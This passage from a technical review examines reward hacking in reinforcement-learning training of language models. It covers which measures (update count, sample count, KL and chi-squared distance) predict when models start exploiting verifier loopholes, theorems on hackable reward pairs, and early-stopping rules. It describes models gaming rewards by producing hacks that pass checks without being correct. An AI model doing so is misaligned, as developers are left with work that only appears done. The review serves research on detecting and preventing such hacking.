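In the examples above, fixing four 50/50 choices of phrasing and raising a hack's rate from 0.1% to 50% both give a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is 15 for the phrasing and 249 for the hack. When the hack's rate has reached 10%, its KL divergence is 0.37 nats and its chi-squared divergence is already 9.8. Chi-squared could therefore give earlier and more specific warning in principle, but it would be hard to estimate because a few responses with very large probability ratios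 dominate the average.

Chi-squared also comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the starting policy's responses, and measure each reward's gain in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

As long as the bracket is positive, the policy is better than the one it started from. If r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation, the guarantee holds while χ² is below 2.8. A hack with a baseline of 0.1% would push χ² to that limit when it reached about 5% of responses, even if no other change in the policy added to χ². The bound therefore gives a safe period, but hacking may begin long after that period ends, or never.

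Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in a setting like Gao's. Without a penalty, the median true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. At the best penalty strength for each measure, it rose to 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with chi-squared. This gap of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between seeds for KL, which was 0.27.

The choice of distance mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy step by step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing the distance between the states and actions that the policies reached removed about a third of the starting policy's losses, while penalizing the distance between individual actions gave no improvement. The two distances are the same for a model that writes a single response, but for agents that use tools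 over many turns, an average KL per action could hide a large change. These experiments measured reward at the end of training, not when hacking began.

### Scoring the clocks against published results

The table includes results from earlier experiments that varied a relevant factor. "Fits" means the quantity had about the same value at the event in question, and "fails" means it did not.

| Result | Updates | Samples | KL distance |
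|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for two policy sizes | Fails: the larger policy covered less KL per update | Fails for the same reason | Fits |
| Gao and colleagues: reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-n | Does not apply | Does not apply | Fails |
| Ackermann and colleagues: more updates between reference resets gave more gold reward at the same KL | Not tested | Not tested | Fails |
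| Çağatan and Akgün: only one of three model sizes overoptimised at similar KL | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Deng and colleagues: more rollouts per prompt brought t50 forward | Fails | Probably fails: onset came after more samples | Not measured |
| Deng and colleagues: designed prompt orders made onset 96.6% later | Fails | Fails | Not measured |
| Khalifa and colleagues: more hacks in the earlier training data brought onset forward | Fails | Fails | Not measured, but the minimum KL moves the right way |
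| Li and colleagues: the learning rate decided whether a shared hack took over in the multiplication task | Fails | Fails | Not measured |
| Li, Wang and colleagues: maths accuracy reached 77% after 122,880 samples at several batch sizes | Fails | Fits, when the learning rate rose with the square root of the batch | Not measured |

Updates predict onset worst of the three, though the table puts them at a disadvantage because every row compares runs that differ in some way. For repeated runs of one recipe, an update count predicts onset as well as a sample count.

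The number of samples fits the results only in the last row, which concerns ordinary learning and a particular rule for the learning rate. KL distance has the only success involving gold reward, but it also has three failures. Nobody measured KL in the coding experiments that measured when hacks spread, so it remains largely untested as a predictor of t50. A developer also can't measure KL until the run has started, whereas the planned numbers of updates and samples are known in advance.

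### Rival predictors

**Proxy score.** In Gao's experiments, best-of-n and reinforcement learning agreed more closely when compared by proxy score than by KL. But runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy score at the same gold reward, so the score would misplace the peak in those runs. Gao and colleagues also could not find a formula that fitted the proxy scores well. The score is even less useful with pass-or-fail rewards, because runs with very different amounts of hacking can all reach the maximum, as in the multiplication task.

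**Cumulative learning rate** is the sum of the learning rates of all updates so far. In the three imagined runs, it gives the same onset points as the KL column: 100, 200 and 100. A developer can calculate it before training, and it accounts for warm-up periods and decaying schedules. It does not account for batch size, prompt order, or any effect of the learning rate beyond changing the speed of training.

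The number of samples, like the number of updates, includes rounds that don't change the model. In the 320-sample runs of *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the program skipped the update when every advantage in the batch was zero, but still counted the round. At the final acceptance rate of 99.4%, this would happen in about nine out of ten rounds if the prompts were equally easy.

Adding up the learning rate times the variance of reward within a group could give a measure that slows down when the rewards no longer differ. Under gradient flow, the growth rate of a hack's odds against a correct answer contains the factor p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail reward with acceptance rate p. This variance is 0.25 at 50% acceptance and 0.01 at 99%, so the same learning rate has about 25 times as much effect at 50%. For GRPO, the standard deviation would probably be a better weight, because the algorithm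 divides by it. The idea is untested, and variance on its own gave no early warning in Prime Intellect's runs.

The number of rewarded hacks accounts for the baseline, unlike a plain sample count. At onset, it ranged from 234 to 804 in Lyu and colleagues' runs, and nobody knows whether that range would hold at another batch size.

The entropy bonus may be a warning sign, since Çağatan and Akgün saw it fall in stable runs and rise in overoptimised ones. The KL distance between consecutive versions of the policy grew in their entropy runs, but also in runs that looked healthy at first. Shrinking PPO's clipping range to 10⁻⁴ did not stop the growth in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The length of the gradient may be another warning sign, since Ackermann and colleagues found that it correlated with the accuracy of the reward.

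SimHack predicts onset by simulation from small runs, and it is the only predictor that researchers have scored against real onset times across many training recipes. It combines the baseline on each problem, the order of the prompts and the effects of chance, rather than relying on one quantity that is constant at onset, but it needs labelled runs in the same environment.

Gold labels are probably unavoidable. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the complete training record is the same whether every accepted response is correct or some are hacks, because training depends only on the verifier's verdicts. That record includes every reward, probability and gradient, and therefore KL distance, proxy score and variance. In one simulation, the researchers scored a single run under different definitions of a correct answer, all consistent with the verifier. Correctness rose throughout under one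 definition and eventually fell under another. Any predictor taken from the training record therefore needs calibration against gold labels in at least one run before it can indicate hacking.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would vary the learning rate and the batch size separately and measure every candidate in the same runs:

1. Use one starting model, one loophole and one prompt order, with reliable labels for hacks and correct answers.
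2. Train at three learning rates (half, equal to and double a reference value) and with 256, 512 and 1,024 samples per update, in all nine combinations. Change the number of prompts per update and keep 16 rollouts per prompt, since group size alters GRPO's advantages.
3. Repeat each combination with ten random seeds.
4. At regular intervals, measure the hack rate, the gold reward and the KL distance of whole responses from the original model on a fixed set of prompts. Record the proxy score, the reward variance and the cumulative learning rate as well.
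5. Date onset by both t50 and the peak of gold reward. Treat a run that never reaches t50 as having an unknown later onset, not as hacking at its last update.
6. For each candidate, compare how much its value at onset varies between recipes with how much it varies between seeds of one recipe. The best predictor has the smallest variation between recipes.

Ten seeds should be enough to separate the main hypotheses. In the large-batch run above, the predicted onsets of 25, 50 and 100 updates differ by much more than the typical gap of about 25% between two groups of five runs. A second set of runs could hold the number of prompts fixed and vary the rollouts per prompt.

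The 90 runs would take about 3,700 GPU-hours, less than half of what the SimHack dataset took. This estimate is based on the roughly 13 GPU-hours per run that Deng and colleagues used for their 0.6-billion-parameter model. It assumes that compute grows with the number of samples and that the half-rate runs last twice as long.

That dataset could answer part of the question with less work, because it already covers several learning rates and numbers of rollouts. Deng and colleagues plan to release it with the text, label and reward of every response. The text is enough to calculate each response's probability under the starting model. Estimating KL distance also requires its probability under the policy that generated it, which would have to come from the saved weights or logged probabilities of those runs.

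## Why do theorems about sets of policies not say when hacking starts?

Measuring onset across many recipes takes thousands of GPU-hours, so a theorem that predicted onset from the two reward functions alone would be valuable. The best-known theorems about reward hacking start from the reward functions, but they prove only that a bad change of policy exists. They don't show whether or when a training run will make that change.

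### Hackable reward pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy here is a complete rule of behaviour. For a language model, it gives a probability to every possible response to every prompt. Let J_proxy(π) and J_gold(π) be the average proxy and gold rewards that policy π earns. The two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

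J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_gold(π′) < J_gold(π)

A proxy and a gold reward are unhackable on a set of policies if no change from one policy in the set to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the gold reward. A proxy that gives every policy the same reward is unhackable but useless, and Skalse and colleagues call it trivial. A proxy that ranks all the policies exactly as the gold reward does is also unhackable, and they call it equivalent. They asked whether any other unhackable proxies exist.

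In one of their examples, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and the owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can never raise its proxy score by switching to fewer rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

The first proxy stops being safe if the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a gold reward of 1.5. Another policy cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, and earns 0.6 on both rewards. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward.

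This is an instance of the main theorem. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any unhackable pair of non-trivial reward functions is equivalent. An open set contains some policy and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

For a single prompt, a policy's average reward is the sum of each response's reward times its probability, so each reward function has a direction of fastest increase that is the same at every policy. Unless the proxy and gold rewards have the same direction, some small shift of probability raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward, and an open set of policies has room for that shift.

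The condition for safety is so strict that a test suite that accepts one wrong program in a billion is hackable on the set of all policies. Skalse and colleagues show that restricting the set to policies with nearly the best proxy reward, or to nearly deterministic policies, does not help. By the same reasoning, the test suite is still hackable on the set of all policies within 0.01 nats of a starting model that gives every response some probability.

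The result is more hopeful for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set always allows some non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies must not all lie on one line. Three policies that hack 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and otherwise give the same answer, lie on one line. Any non-trivial reward either rises or falls along it, so two such rewards rank the policies in the same order or in opposite orders.

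Strictly, neither theorem covers language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 300 tokens, and a model with 10 billion weights can vary their probabilities in at most 10 billion independent directions. The policies it can represent therefore contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues give one example of an infinite set without an open subset that allows an unhackable proxy and one that does not, but they do not resolve the general case. Still, hacking runs show that many practical proxies are hackable, because the runs produce the two policies that the definition of hackability requires.

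### One reward pair, two runs

The theorems refer to an environment, a set of policies and two reward functions, but not to the learning rate, batch size, number of updates or starting model. Skalse and colleagues deliberately left out the path of training because optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood. The theorems therefore give the same result for every training recipe and cannot explain why one recipe leads to hacking and another does not.

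Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a correct one, a hack, and a wrong one that the verifier rejects. The gold reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other two. The proxy reward is 1 for the correct answer, 1.5 for the hack and 0 for the wrong answer. The starting model gives the correct answer 10% of the time and the hack 0.1% of the time. This pair of rewards is hackable on the set of all policies, because always hacking has a higher proxy reward and a lower gold reward than always answering correctly.

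Two runs now train for 100 updates with natural policy gradient, which here multiplies every answer's probability by exp(η × its proxy reward) before rescaling. The step size η is 0.03 in the slow run and 0.12 in the fast run. The figures are percentages of answers:

| Update | Slow run: correct | Slow run: hacks | Fast run: correct | Fast run: hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
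| 25 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 67.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 33.0 | 0.7 | 81.8 | 16.4 |
| 75 | 50.5 | 1.6 | 52.6 | 47.3 |
| 100 | 67.0 | 3.0 | 19.9 | 80.1 |

In the fast run, gold reward peaks at update 42 and t50 is update 77. In the slow run, gold reward is still rising when training stops. With more training, it would have peaked at about update 167, and t50 would have been update 308. Both runs have the same reward pair, policy set and starting model, so nothing in the theorem distinguishes them. This example also makes prediction as easy as possible, because the step size changes only the speed.

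### Can the policy set be the run's own checkpoints?

One repair is to restrict the policy set to the policies that a run visits. In the slow run, proxy and gold reward both rise at every update, so the pair is then unhackable relative to the run's 101 checkpoints. In the fast run, the pair is still hackable because the policy at update 100 has a higher proxy reward and a lower gold reward than the policy at update 50.

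But the repaired definition only describes what happened. If the proxy reward rises throughout a run, the pair becomes hackable at the first checkpoint whose gold reward is below that of an earlier one. This is the peak-of-gold criterion for onset. Applying it requires the gold reward of every checkpoint, and by then the developer can already see the peak. Predicting whether the pair will become hackable would mean predicting the checkpoints, which depend on the learning rate, the batch size, the prompt order and chance.

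Under the definition in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), a single update induces reward hacking if it raises the proxy reward and lowers the intended reward. The paper presents this as a complement to hackability, which is defined over a set of policies. For gradient flow, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives the exact condition under which a training run passes through two policies, one with a higher proxy reward and a lower intended reward than the other.

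The repair has other weaknesses:

- The definition ignores which policy came first. A model that unlearns a hack, so that its proxy reward falls while its gold reward rises, also makes the pair hackable.
- A run with 100 checkpoints has 4,950 pairs of them. With noisy measurements, a few are almost certain to show a small reversal that means nothing. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting only differences in gold reward above some tolerance.
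- The theorem for finite sets promises that some unhackable proxy exists for the checkpoints. A developer could identify it only after the run, and training on it would lead to different checkpoints.

### What the best policy looks like

A different group of theorems describes where training ends up if it succeeds. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the policy that maximises the proxy reward minus the penalty gives each response y a probability proportional to

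π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ)

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model and r(y) its proxy reward. Two responses with equal rewards have the same exponential factor, so the odds between them stay as they were in the starting model.

Suppose a pass-or-fail verifier accepts both the correct answer and a hack, which the model initially gives 10% and 1% of the time. With λ = 0.2, the exponential factor for accepted answers is e⁵, or about 148. The best policy is correct 86.2% of the time and hacks 8.6% of the time. Hacks are more common than before, but they still make up one in eleven accepted answers. Li, Pandey and Chen describe training as a filter that changes how often the model gives an accepted answer, but not which accepted answers it prefers.

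The odds stay constant only within each prompt. For example, a model might start with 90% correct answers and no hacks on an easy prompt, and with 1% correct answers and 9% hacks on a hard one. As the penalty weakens towards zero, the easy prompt approaches 100% correct answers, and the hard one approaches 10% correct answers and 90% hacks. The average hack rate rises from 4.5% to 45%, even though the mixture of accepted answers stays the same on each prompt. In the multiplication task of Li, Pandey and Chen, this effect alone would raise the overall share of hacks among accepted answers by 5.7 percentage points.

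Without a KL penalty, a pass-or-fail reward has no single best policy, because always answering correctly, always hacking and any mixture of the two all earn the maximum reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the term that selects one of these policies. Without the penalty, which one the model reaches depends on the path of training.

Real training can also break the prediction of constant odds. In the multiplication task, hacks became more or less likely relative to correct answers depending on the learning rate. The prediction does hold throughout training under the idealised rule of the two runs above, where the policy after t updates is exactly the best policy for a penalty of 1/(ηt), so training longer is equivalent to weakening the penalty.

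A theorem may correctly identify the policy that training converges on without showing when it gets there. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO with two rewards added together, one for a correct answer and one for an easier goal such as brevity. It proves that, in a model with three possible strategies, the policy always converges on the one that favours the easier goal, for any step size and any starting probabilities. In one calculation, the policy first moved towards the strategy that favours correct answers and switched only later. In the paper's experiments with language models, giving the easier reward less weight delayed the collapse in correctness but did not prevent it.

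### Theorems with training time in them

A theorem can bear on onset if it follows the path of training. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove a result that includes both the learning rate and the number of updates. They measure coverage, the average number of samples a policy needs to produce one of the best-scoring responses. They then construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six samples, yet plain policy gradient makes the best response exponentially rare before it recovers. Reaching a reward within ε of the maximum and staying there takes at least on the order of

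C/(α√ε)

updates, where α is the learning rate and C the coverage at its worst, which grows exponentially with 1/√ε. Halving the learning rate doubles this minimum. The delay occurs even with exact gradients and with a KL penalty of any strength.

If the best-scoring response were a hack, training would take a very long time to reach it, even though every theorem about the optimum would predict hacking. But the result is for a specially constructed problem and does not show how common such delays are.

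Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied what reward errors do under gradient flow, for a single prompt and a policy whose logits are linear in its weights. They divide errors into three kinds:

- Harmful errors lower the gold reward or slow its growth. A high proxy reward for a bad response is the usual example.
- Benign errors have almost no effect. An error usually does no harm if the response's proxy reward is below the starting model's average, because training then makes the response rarer.
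- Beneficial errors speed up the growth of gold reward. For example, a low proxy reward for a mediocre response can stop the policy from settling on it.

An error on a response that the starting model almost never gives is also benign, for a limited time. Let p0 be the total probability of the responses with wrong rewards, Δ the largest error and B the largest length of a response's feature vector. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the proxy and training on the gold reward give policies within ε of each other, in total variation distance, up to training time T, provided that

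p0 ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

Solving for T gives a guaranteed safe period:

T = ln(2ε/(Δ·p0)) / (10B²)

With Δ = B = 1 and a tolerance ε of 1%, T is 0.30 for a baseline hack rate of 0.1% and 0.99 for a baseline of one in a million. At a learning rate of 0.01, these periods last 30 and 99 updates. Predicting onset requires a statement like this, which combines the baseline hack rate with the learning rate and the number of updates.

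The guarantee is very conservative, though. In the two-answer case behind the inverse law, a hack whose reward is higher by 1 takes a training time of about 457 to grow from 0.1% to 1.1%, roughly 1,500 times the guaranteed period. The theorem also leaves out random batches and the influence of prompts on one another, both of which affect onset in real runs.

Shang and colleagues point out that reward errors that change the ranking of policies can be harmless or even helpful, while errors that preserve the ranking can slow learning. A hackable proxy can therefore be better to train on than an unhackable one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two constraints. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, rewarding partial success could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success could lead it to learn both.

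Their theory did less well at choosing between reward models. They adjusted the usual accuracy score so that it ignored errors the theory classes as benign, and tested it on four language models, each trained with 13 reward models. The adjusted score usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than the ordinary one, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4.

### Why gold reward turns down at an edge

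*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise and fall of gold reward geometrically. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the point roughly in the direction that increases proxy reward fastest. If the angle between the proxy and gold directions is less than 90°, gold reward rises at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it must turn to follow that face, and the new direction may lower gold reward.

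With one prompt and three answers, the set of policies is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer. With the rewards and starting point of the two runs above, the steepest path moves probability away from the rejected answer, one-fifth of it to the correct answer and four-fifths to the hack. Gold reward rises from 10% to 28% by the time the rejected answer has no probability left. The path then turns along the edge towards the corner where the model always hacks, and gold reward falls to zero.

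The two runs followed a different path. They had the same rewards and the same start, but their gold reward peaked at about 85%, because their rule changes each answer's probability in proportion to its current value, which slows the growth of a rare hack. The geometry explains why there is a turning point, but the height of the peak depends on the algorithm.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping early. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and gold directions. Training should stop when

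(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy direction)

In the triangle, the proxy direction has length 1.08. The proxy gains 1.08 per unit of distance before the turn and 0.35 after it. The true angle is 79°, so the threshold is 1.06 and the rule stops training exactly at the turn. If a designer wrongly believed the angle was at most 15°, the threshold would be 0.28, which is below 0.35, so training would continue past the turn and the model would hack.

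They tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and trees. Gold reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and the rule prevented the fall in all of them. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any gold reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the real one would have kept rising.

These experiments did not vary a learning rate or batch size. The researchers calculated the best policy at each strength of regularisation and treated weaker regularisation as more optimisation. Using the rule on a language model would also require estimating the angle and distances in a space with one coordinate for every possible response.

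### How bad the hacking is

Hackability doesn't measure severity or timing. A pair is hackable whether gold reward drops from 81.8% to 81.7% or all the way to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a good definition needs a threshold for the true reward, below which a policy counts as hacking. If that threshold were the starting model's gold reward, the fast run would not yet count as hacking at update 100, when it still answered correctly twice as often as at the start.

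Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, note that a hackable pair does not tell us whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. They propose two reference points. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the AI system. The orthogonal value is the value of a world that bears no relation to human preferences, for example one without the benefits of past human work. Performance is catastrophic to degree w, between 0 and 1, if it is no higher than

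w × (orthogonal value) + (1 − w) × (baseline value)

In the simplest example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. If a robot knocks over a vase, the value is only slightly below the baseline. The definition applies to outcomes and includes no training settings, so it could be used to measure how much harm a run's hacking does, but not when the hacking begins.

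### What the theorems are good for

The theorems about policy sets show that a developer cannot defend a proxy by pointing out that its flaw is small or that the policy will stay close to the starting model. Unless the proxy ranks policies as the gold reward does, the defence has to rest on limits to the available policies or to the optimisation. Skalse and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. They also state that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

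The theorem about the optimum provides a baseline for experiments. If hacks become a larger share of accepted answers on a single prompt, and the verifier gives all accepted answers the same reward, something the optimum leaves out must be the cause, such as shared weights, the optimiser or random batches. A rise in the share across all prompts is not evidence of such a cause, because filtering alone can produce it.

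To connect their definition with training, Skalse and colleagues suggest that future work weigh each bad change of policy by how likely optimisation is to encounter it. A behaviour with low proxy reward and high gold reward matters little if training would never find it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change on the way. These probabilities depend on the training recipe, and no theory yet predicts them for language models. The simulator of Deng and colleagues estimates something close to them for planted loopholes, but only from real training runs.
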